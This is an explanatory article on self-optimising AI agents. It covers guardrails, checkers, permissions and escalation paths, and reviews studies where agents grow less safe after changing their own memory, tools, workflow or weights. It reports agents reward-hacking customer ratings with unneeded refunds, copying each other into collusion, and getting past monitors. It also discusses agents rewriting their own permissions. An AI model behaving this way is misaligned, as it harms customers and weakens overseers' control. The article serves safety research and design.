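# Adaptive guardrails and escalation paths for AI agents that change themselves

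## What are self-optimising agents, guardrails and escalation paths?

A self-optimising agent is an AI agent that uses its own experience to change how it behaves. It may keep notes on past tasks, rewrite its instructions, build new tools, reorder the steps of its work or retrain its underlying model. Researchers mostly call such systems "self-evolving" or "self-improving" agents. A guardrail is a mechanism that checks, limits or blocks what an agent does or how it changes. An escalation path is a predefined route for passing a decision or an alarm from the agent to a person or another system. Organisations usually test an agent before they deploy it, but a self-optimising agent changes after the test.

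### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can read a receipt but cannot file an expense claim. It becomes an agent when software around it carries out the actions it specifies and feeds the results back. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In the post's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

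Engineers call the software around an AI model its harness. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution in its task environment, including the instructions, memory, tool connections, permissions and logs. The harness can matter as much as the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy on a set of programming problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, above the newer GPT-4 without such a loop. Liu concludes that testing the model alone is insufficient and that evaluators should test the model and harness together.

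### The four parts an agent can alter

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) divide what an agent can change about itself into model, memory, tools and workflow. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) use much the same division.

- Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output. An agent can change them by training on material it has produced itself. In Absolute-Zero, a system that Shao and colleagues tested, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them.
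- Memory is stored text that the harness puts before the model in later tasks. The coding agent SE-Agent distils strategies from its past attempts and consults them when it meets a new problem.
- Tools are programs the model can call, such as a database query or a payment service. Some agents write new tools and keep them for reuse, or fetch them from public code repositories.
- Workflow is the order of the steps and the division of labour between several agents or several calls to the model. AFlow, another system in the same experiments, searches through possible workflows and uses the results of running them as its guide.

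An agent's standing instructions have no line of their own here. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, widen the second part to "memory and context", which has room for them. (Anthropic's post also counts four components, but they are the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. That list describes what an agent consists of and where it runs, rather than what it can alter.)

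Changing the weights takes training and access to the model's internals, but Wei and colleagues point out that changing the rest takes neither. A company that rents a model over the internet can therefore still end up with a self-optimising agent. Text and code also have the advantage that a person can read them and compare versions.

Many agents store information without changing themselves in this sense. Wei and colleagues require that an agent use feedback from its own runs to revise itself, remain able to do so again, and load the result in later runs. They exclude an agent that only appends to a log or shortens a long conversation under fixed rules. They reserve "self-improvement" for a gain shown by comparison. "Self-optimising" describes the aim of the process, and a given change may well make the agent worse.

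### An invented example

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, and it may pay refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. Customers rate the conversation afterwards. The agent keeps notes on what earned good ratings, and each night it may rewrite its own instructions based on those notes.

Shao and colleagues give a similar example, in which a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback, so the agent starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them. They call this misevolution, meaning self-change that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour even without an outside attacker. They tested for it in all four parts of the agent.

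### The loop of self-change

Shao and colleagues write a single round of self-change as

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the agent before the change, consisting of its model, memory, tools and workflow. The trajectory $\tau$ (tau) is the sequence of situations and actions recorded during one task. For the shop, it would include the customer's complaint, the order record, the agent's replies and the payment. The feedback $r$ may come from outside, like a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function $f$ is any procedure that uses $\theta$, $\tau$ and $r$ to produce a new version of the agent, $\theta'$, by changing one or more of its parts.

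Each round starts from the version the previous round produced, so $\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$. If the shop tested version $\theta_0$ and the agent has since changed itself on ninety nights, customers are dealing with version $\theta_{90}$.

The single letter $f$ hides several decisions, which Chen and colleagues separate. In the refund agent the whole loop would run like this:

1. The agent acts. It handles the day's requests and leaves a trajectory for each.
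2. It receives feedback. Customers who got their money quickly gave five stars.
3. It proposes a change. From its notes it drafts a new instruction: offer a refund early in the conversation.
4. An acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether to keep a proposed change, accepts or rejects the draft. Rejecting every candidate is always an option, and then the old version stays in place.
5. The system commits the accepted change, that is, it writes the new instruction into storage, and the next day's conversations run on it. It can also quarantine a change instead of putting it to use.

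Chen and colleagues give the gate two inputs, an estimate of how useful the change is and evidence that it is safe and authorised. Designers have an obvious measure of usefulness. Shao and colleagues describe the usual goal as choosing the $f$ that maximises total utility over a run of tasks, where utility is typically a function of the agent's performance. The early-refund instruction would score very well on that measure because it would raise ratings. Chen and colleagues object that a change's local success shows that it is useful but does not authorise its broader use. Passing the authorisation check is not enough either, because the check covers only the requirements that somebody has written into it.

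The agent goes wrong when it turns an observation about some customers into an instruction for dealing with all of them. This can happen even if there was nothing wrong in the conversations it learned from and every one of those quick refunds was due. A reviewer who reads only the original conversations, or only the next refund, can miss this generalisation.

### Three places for a guardrail

The easiest place to add a guardrail is the agent's instructions, where it can take a single sentence. Anthropic's post gives the example of a harness that tells Claude to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Such a rule works only when the model follows it, and the refund agent, which may rewrite its instructions, could remove it in one night's edit.

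A separate checker, often a second language model, can instead read the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for the user's approval with such a checker. The checker sees the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. Some actions are not checked, such as reading files and editing files inside the user's project. Every checker leaves some actions unchecked, and which ones it leaves matters more when the agent is self-optimising. The shop's checker, for example, might examine every refund but not the nightly rewrite of the instructions behind them.

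Permissions sit in the systems the agent uses. If the shop's payment service rejects every refund above $100 that lacks a supervisor's approval, it will do so however the agent's instructions change. Users of Anthropic's products can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Liu recommends explicit approval gates and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agents starts from a similar idea. The first of its four headings covers limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI). However, permissions take no account of purpose, so a payment service that stops one unapproved refund of $150 will still pass two hundred unjustified refunds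 of $40.

Deployed products combine the three. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code applies its permission rules first, and the checker then evaluates any action the rules don't settle. Auto mode ignores any permission broad enough to let arbitrary commands skip the checker. Permissions also need protection from the agent. Wei and colleagues count them as part of the harness, so an agent that can freely change its harness could rewrite them. Auto mode's default rules therefore block an agent from modifying its own permission settings.

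### False alarms and missed harms

A checker makes an error when it blocks a harmless action (a false positive, or false alarm) or lets a harmful one through (a false negative, or missed harm). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the checker blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through.

Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The checker works in two stages: a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower review, with written reasoning, of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, the checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which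 the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, so the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

As a purely arithmetical example, suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily decisions made by the invented shop's agent are harmful. At these rates, the quick filter alone would raise about 83 false alarms a day and miss one or two harmful decisions. The full checker would raise about 4 false alarms and miss 3 or 4 harmful decisions. Staff would probably prefer the full checker, and they might be right for refunds under $100.

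Now suppose the agent changes itself in a way that raises its harmful decisions from 20 to 100 a day. If the checker's error rates stay the same, it will miss 17 of them a day. But the rates are unlikely to stay the same if the agent has started to make a kind of mistake that was rare when the engineers tuned the checker.

### What an escalation path contains

An agent can respond to a block without involving a person. When the auto mode checker blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to proceed, so most false alarms lead to just one retry. Escalation begins when retrying stops working. An escalation path has four elements, which the designer has to decide in advance.

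| Element | Claude Code in auto mode | The invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session | A refund above $100, or a proposed new rule about who gets refunds |
| Who receives it | The user | The supervisor on shift |
| What the agent does meanwhile | It stops | It tells the customer that a person will decide, serves other customers, and leaves its instructions alone |
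| What the recipient can order | Approve or refuse further actions one by one | Pay, refuse, discard the proposed rule, or restore last week's instructions |

Claude Code can also run unattended, in which case no one can receive the escalation and the software ends the process instead.

The shop's escalation path carries changes the agent proposes to itself as well as refunds, because a supervisor who sees only the large refunds has no say over the rule that produces hundreds of small ones. Restoring last week's instructions is also harder than it sounds, since the agent may have built other changes on the bad one. Chen and colleagues found only sparse evidence on how to repair those later changes.

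Regulators have begun to write parts of this down. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the framework above, asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must give approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks them to regularly audit whether this oversight still works, because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

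"Adaptive" can describe the agent or the guardrail. An agent adapts when experience changes its memory, tools, workflow or weights. A guardrail is adaptive if its own rules, thresholds or checks change during deployment, whether or not the agent it monitors changes. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* is about guardrails whose tools evolve.

Auto mode's checker is a simple example of a guardrail that people updated. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore make a guardrail miss attacks it used to catch, so the update needs its own test.

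Both kinds of adaptation can happen at once. If the refund agent rewrites its instructions every night and the shop retunes its checker every week, then on most days nobody has tested the current agent against the current checker. Liu advises evaluating the model and harness as a pair, but each accepted self-change creates a new pair, and the earlier results describe the old one. The shop could rerun the full set of tests every morning, but that would be expensive and would work only if the tests could detect what had changed.

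## What happens to an agent's behaviour when it changes itself?

Researchers usually study this by running safety tests on an agent, letting it change itself, and running the same tests again. Shao and colleagues did this for changes to model weights, memory and workflow, and tested changes to tools separately. The agents mostly became less safe, but they also became better at their work. The coding agent SE-Agent went from solving 46% of 50 programming problems to 60% after three rounds of building up memory, so an operator who watched only task performance would have kept the changes.

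### Self-training wears safety down gradually

The clearest evidence that an agent can become less safe by changing its own weights comes from Absolute-Zero, a method that trains a model on coding problems it sets itself. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell in all four models, by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. They also tested the two models specialised in code on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs, and found a much larger fall. The smaller model's refusal rate dropped from 31.3% to 0.6% (a single request), and the larger model's dropped from 32.5% to 5.0%. The fall may have been larger on RedCode-Gen because the models had trained on coding.

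To see how the decline happened, the researchers repeated the training on two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually throughout, and no single step accounted for the decline.

The problems and solutions that the model had written for itself were ordinary coding exercises with nothing harmful in them, so harmful training material could not explain why it became less safe. When the researchers trained the smaller coding model to imitate the correct solutions directly, its rate of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the usual self-training. They suspect that the pressure to get better at a task overwrites safety training that was shallow to begin with, though this is a preliminary conclusion from one model. In practice, an agent could become less safe even if a filter found nothing harmful in its training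 material.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, practises on tasks that a second model makes steadily harder. After training, its rate of completed unsafe actions on 140 test cases rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It had previously refused to splice a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare people on social media, but after training it opened the editing program and started work. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in cases involving CAPTCHAs.

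### Memory can change behaviour abruptly

SE-Agent's results suggest that adding memory can do as much harm as changing a model's weights. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, SE-Agent refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests without its memory and 54.4% with it. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses with memory counted as neither a refusal nor a success.

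Some of that fall may come from the way the researchers presented the memory. Before the change, the model's instructions said only that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also told it to learn from earlier successful tasks and use those strategies to complete the current one. The instruction to complete the task may itself make a model refuse less often, whatever its notes contain. The experiment did not test the same wording with irrelevant notes.

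Shao and colleagues tested what agents learn from ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave the agent six past experiences for each case, three successes and three failures. In these experiences, an action that was wrong for the new request had scored well. In one case, a customer only asks what the exchange policy is, and the agent issues a refund. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, meaning that the agent finds a shortcut to a good score that sacrifices what the score was supposed to measure.

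All seven models tested behaved safely in every case when they had no memory. With memory, the number of unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stakes affected how some models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the misleading record in all ten service cases and in none of the ten finance cases. When a user with a gunshot wound asked whether to go to hospital, it advised calling an ambulance at once, even though its records showed low satisfaction with that advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing.

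These histories were written by hand. To watch a history build up, the researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with one copy of Qwen2.5-72B playing the customers and another playing the agent. After each round the agent stored the rating it had received, and every ten rounds they gave it ten test queries. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that this happened because, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had paid a refund on an unreasonable request and the customer had given it a high rating. From then on the agent treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

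The invented shop's refund agent could fail this way. Its supervisors might test it after fifty nights and find nothing wrong, only for one generous decision to change its behaviour a few nights later. If the decline were gradual, regular tests might pick up the trend. However, the evidence for this contrast between gradual and abrupt change comes from one training method and one simulation, which used different models and tests. That is too little to assume that updating an agent's weights always changes its behaviour gradually, or that updating its memory always changes it abruptly.

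Memory can also do harm even when nothing in it suggests a bad action. In 30 tasks that required a tool, the researchers disabled the tool and counted how often the agent invented a result. Adding a library of about 1,300 ordinary plans from earlier tasks raised the rate from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each increase is only three cases, so the evidence is weak.

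### Tools and workflows carry mistakes into new tasks

An agent that writes a tool for one job may reuse it on another where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks around known types of software vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive, and may write a tool to do so, then has to unpack one that someone may have tampered with. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The figure "over 76%" appears in the paper's introduction, but it fits only GPT-4o.) The tool was defective in a little over half of the unsafe cases. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it.

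The 65.5% average is high, but it does not show how much of the danger came from reuse. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to have the same models do the second task with newly written code, which might have been just as insecure. One of their hand-made examples shows the effect of reuse more directly. An agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, which was adequate for that job, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

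Agents did even worse with tools they fetched from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package each one as a tool. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused one. But the instructions told the models to read mainly the project's introductory file and to treat the code as reference. The low rates therefore reflect how agents behave when nobody asks them to look for danger, and may understate what they could find.

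Changes to the workflow were the least obvious source of trouble. AFlow spent 20 rounds improving Qwen2.5-72B's workflow for solving coding problems, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the success rate of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and had the model choose among them. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for a malicious program.

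### The remedies recovered only part of the lost safety

Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. For the weights, they trained the altered model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they told the model to avoid unsafe answers when choosing among the three.

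| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-change | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (misleading ratings, average of models) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

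The extra training restored about 70% of what the weights had lost, but the loss was small, and the method needs outside data and human supervision. The instructions restored roughly a quarter of the lost refusals for both SE-Agent and AFlow. The memory instruction did little harm to SE-Agent's performance, since the agent still solved 60% of its programming problems with it in place. The researchers point out that somebody has to find the dangerous step in a workflow before they can attach a warning to it, and nobody knows in advance which steps the search will produce.

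Warning the agents helped most with outside software. When told to assess a project's safety and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of malicious projects, up from 7.28%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.70%. Both still let through about three in ten. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed automatically scanning the code before storing it and checking it again at each reuse, but they tested neither measure.

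### Rewarded shortcuts and imitation

In the refund simulation, one agent learns one bad lesson. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies how such lessons take hold and whether they pass from agent to agent. Alignment here means a model behaves as its developers intended, and the tipping process is the shift from trained behaviour to whatever recent rewards favour. During these experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed and only the history of actions and rewards in its prompt grew.

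In the single-agent experiment, a model solved mathematics problems and could either use a coding tool at a cost of 0.7 units or reason without it at a cost of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the model could solve an easy problem either way, skipping the tool left it with 1.0 unit instead of 0.5. On a hard problem the tool was worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than

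$$\frac{0.7 - 0.2}{5.0} = 10\ \text{percentage points.}$$

Han and colleagues gave each model zero to five easy problems before testing it on hard ones. They used the original Qwen3-4B and two versions trained to favour the tool. One was trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and the other with GRPO, using a numerical reward for correct answers and tool use. They included GPT-4.1-mini for comparison.

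| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after 0 → 5 easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, after 0 → 5 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two trained versions began ahead of the original model but finished behind it. They had learned correctly that the tool was a waste on easy problems, but they applied that lesson to hard ones too, as the refund agent did with its quick refunds. The word "tipping" fits these results less well, because tool use fell over several steps and accuracy moved up and down along the way. Failing to use a calculator is also very different from helping to write malware, so this experiment is better evidence about how trained habits fade than about harm.

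To study imitation, the researchers had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game for three rounds. Each agent decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by a factor of 1.2, and if too few did, it shrank by a factor of 0.8. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. If $p$ is the probability that enough agents collude, colluding raises an agent's expected capital when

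$$1.2p + 0.8(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Whether an agent colludes depends on what it expects the others to do, and after each round every agent saw what all the others had done. With a threshold of four colluders, training against collusion reduced the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rates then climbed again. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and the agents cited the earlier success in their written reasoning. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts by agents with the same training failed, and collusion died out almost completely.

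Training worked better in a bargaining experiment. Eight agents split into two groups, one told to push a shared value up and the other to push it down, and negotiated for six rounds. Agents in a small minority often proposed moves against their own group's goal. These lapses became more common over the rounds for the original Qwen3-4B and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed rare for a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role. The same kind of training had failed to preserve tool use, so its success in this experiment does not guarantee success in other settings.

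### Newer models show the effect too

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tested three newer ones: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each ran a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did a series of ordinary tasks, during which it could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and gave new tasks, all of which could be completed safely, to both this assistant and an otherwise identical one that had never changed itself. The experiment involved no attacker.

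The altered assistants completed 47.2% of the new tasks, against 35.7% for the unaltered ones, but they also failed more safety tests. The researchers chose these tests using an automatic search, which rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions on which the altered assistant failed and the unaltered one did not. Because of this selection, the unaltered assistants failed none of the 720 tests, while the altered ones failed 316 (43.9%). Over all the versions that the search tried, the altered assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unaltered ones 833 (24.3%). This eight-point difference is too large to be chance and is the better measure of what self-change added, although the search was steering these tasks towards failure too.

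In the selected tests, changes to tools led to failure most often (55.8%), followed by changes to instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One assistant had rewritten a tool so that it removed sensitive details only when told to. Others had added rules containing words such as "always", and these rules overrode the safety rules at the top of their instructions.

Das and colleagues also tried a guardrail that checks the reasoning a model writes before it acts. For Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from altered instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools, where the agent's reasoning can show no sign of the fault.

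Failure rates were 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. Kimi K2.5 also judged every result, including its own. The tests differ from those of Shao and colleagues, so nobody can tell from the two sets of figures whether models are becoming more resistant.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves for reuse. It tested 21 combinations of four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and six methods of learning skills, all with the same recent model, MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers erased everything except the skill library between tasks, so any later change in behaviour had to come from the library. In one example, a user asks for an automatic script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and has the agent save this as standard practice. Many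 tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

For that to happen, the agent has to write the unsafe skill, retrieve it later and follow it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 did harm there. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious by design, so this is not misevolution in the strict sense. Replacing those nine with harmless tasks reduced average harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in two combinations examined more closely, the rate was 16.0% with no malicious tasks and 35.3% with three. Self-change can apparently cause some harm without malicious requests, but a few such requests make the harm much worse.

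Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, has a second model review each new skill and delete or narrow the unsafe parts without adding anything. It also ranks skills by usefulness minus risk when the agent retrieves them, and retires those that are repeatedly involved in harmful outcomes. With OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of ordinary tasks there also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it gave 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. A version that applied the same controls based only on usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so much of the improvement may come from keeping the skill library in better order. This result comes from one agent program and two learning methods.

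Taken together, the two later studies extend the finding to four models of 2026. Neither tested the strongest models available that autumn.

### How often does this happen in deployment?

None of these four studies measured agents in real use, so their percentages don't estimate how often a deployed agent will go wrong. Shao and colleagues wrote their 40 memory cases so that the highly rated action would be the wrong one. Das and colleagues searched for failures and caution that the ones they found may not be representative. Simulated feedback can also be stranger than real feedback. For example, the rating instructions that Shao and colleagues print for their simulated conversations describe a customer who gives high marks only to a salesperson who lies about a drone. Real customers sometimes reward bad service, but a shop would need its own records to know how often.

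The laboratory figures could also be too low. SE-Agent built up its memory over three rounds and the mathematics models were given at most five easy problems, whereas a deployed agent might change itself every night for a year. Most of the experiments changed one part of the agent at a time, and changes that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. On the other hand, the main experiments had no safety check between a proposed change and its use. A company that reviewed every change would presumably stop some of the bad ones.

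An operator could get a better estimate by using the paired design of Das and colleagues. The refund shop could keep a frozen copy of the agent it first tested and run it on the same 1,000 daily requests, without letting it pay any refunds. If the two versions disagreed on 40 requests, staff could read those 40 and judge which version was right. This would show how much harm the self-changes had added on real requests, but not how many mistakes the two versions share. Even an unchanged agent can make many mistakes. In SEABench, assistants that had never changed themselves failed almost a quarter of all attempts.

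## Why is the changed behaviour hard to predict?

Comparing an agent with a frozen copy shows what its past changes have done, but an operator also wants to know what the next change will do before it affects customers. Two of the obstacles to predicting this are mathematical. No procedure can judge every possible program, and a limited amount of data can support conclusions about only a limited range of changes. The other obstacles come from how people build and use agents. Changes interact, agents apply them in situations nobody anticipated, and each change alters the data that people use to judge the next. The mathematical results are proven, but they rest on assumptions that many agents don't meet. The practical obstacles describe real agents better, although the evidence for them is weaker.

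### No checker can judge every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this result to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem applies only to what a program does, so a checker can still easily find out whether a program's text contains the word "refund". But no checker can decide for every possible program whether it will ever pay a refund that isn't due.

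*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. If a checker could always tell whether a program harms people, it could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. For any harmless program, someone could write a new one that runs it and then does something harmful if it ever finishes. The new program does harm exactly when the old one stops, so checking the new one for harm would reveal whether the old one stops. The researchers assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment, by which they mean stopping it whenever it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise.

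The proof rules out a checker that stops every harmful action and never blocks a harmless one, but a checker can still be safe if it blocks some harmless actions too. The invented shop's payment service stops every unapproved refund above $100 without predicting anything, so some customers wait longer for money they are owed. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that engineers can prove properties of restricted programs, as they do for train scheduling. They doubt that anyone could restrict a superintelligence this way and still use it against epidemics or poverty.

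*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that engineers need to judge only the particular program they are building. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is a good answer to the claim that safety is impossible, although CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

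An agent that writes and runs its own tools comes closer to the "any program whatsoever" assumption than one that only edits its notes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers both a fixed system and one that changes itself after it has been certified. For the fixed system, he argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", even across finite machines such as real computers. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, de Melo (2024) argues for building alignment into the architecture and guaranteeing that the system halts.

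These results do little to explain why the refund agent goes wrong. A language model that writes a reply of limited length always stops, but nobody has a practical way to work out the reply from the model's weights except by running the model. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program is safe, but a shop may still be able to prove something about a narrow design.

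### Limited data can vouch for only so many changes

If a proof isn't available, the shop can test each change on past cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when such tests remain useful for an agent that also changes what it is able to learn. They treat the agent as a predictor that gives an answer for each case. Its risk is its average error over all the cases it might meet. Nobody can observe this directly, so the agent has to estimate it from a sample. The estimate becomes unreliable if the agent picks its predictor from a family too flexible for the sample size.

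Capacity measures that flexibility. Wang and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose a rule decides refunds only by whether the amount is above or below one cut-off, paying below it and refusing above it, or the reverse. For requests of $20 and $50, such rules can produce all four patterns of paying and refusing. For $20, $50 and $80, no such rule can pay $20 and $80 but refuse $50, so the capacity is two. Each further cut-off raises the capacity by one. Rules with up to 49 cut-offs can therefore match any set of answers to 50 past requests, even answers chosen by coin toss, so a perfect score on those 50 doesn't show whether a rule will decide the next request correctly.

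In the paper's own example, an agent adds a term to a polynomial whenever doing so improves its score, which has the same effect as allowing another cut-off. Every step looks like progress, and without a limit the capacity grows for ever. The main theorem states that finite data can support a guarantee, whatever the cases turn out to be like, if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K < \infty$$

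where $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contains every predictor that the agent's own way of accepting changes could lead it to. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version with a single fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but if the agent may swap that rule for any other rule each night, the whole collection has no limit.

To keep an agent within this boundary, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance gate with two conditions, which they call the two-gate rule. The new version must come from a family of predictors, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most $K$. It must also beat the old version on separate validation cases by a set margin:

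$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error on the validation cases, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between that error and the true risk. $\varepsilon_V$ is counted twice because the validation error may understate the new version's risk and overstate the old one's. When both conditions hold, each accepted change lowers the true risk by at least $\tau$, with a probability that the designer chooses. This also limits the number of changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 20%, the best achievable is 10%, and $\tau$ is two percentage points, the gate will accept at most five changes.

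The margin can be very demanding. Apart from a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ validation cases and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. Taking the constant as 1 for illustration, a capacity of 10, a 5% chance of failure and 1,300 cases give an $\varepsilon_V$ of ten percentage points. The new version would then have to beat the old one by more than 20 points, which is impossible if the old one is wrong only 15% of the time. Reducing $\varepsilon_V$ to one point takes 130,000 cases, or 130 days of the shop's requests, all checked by staff.

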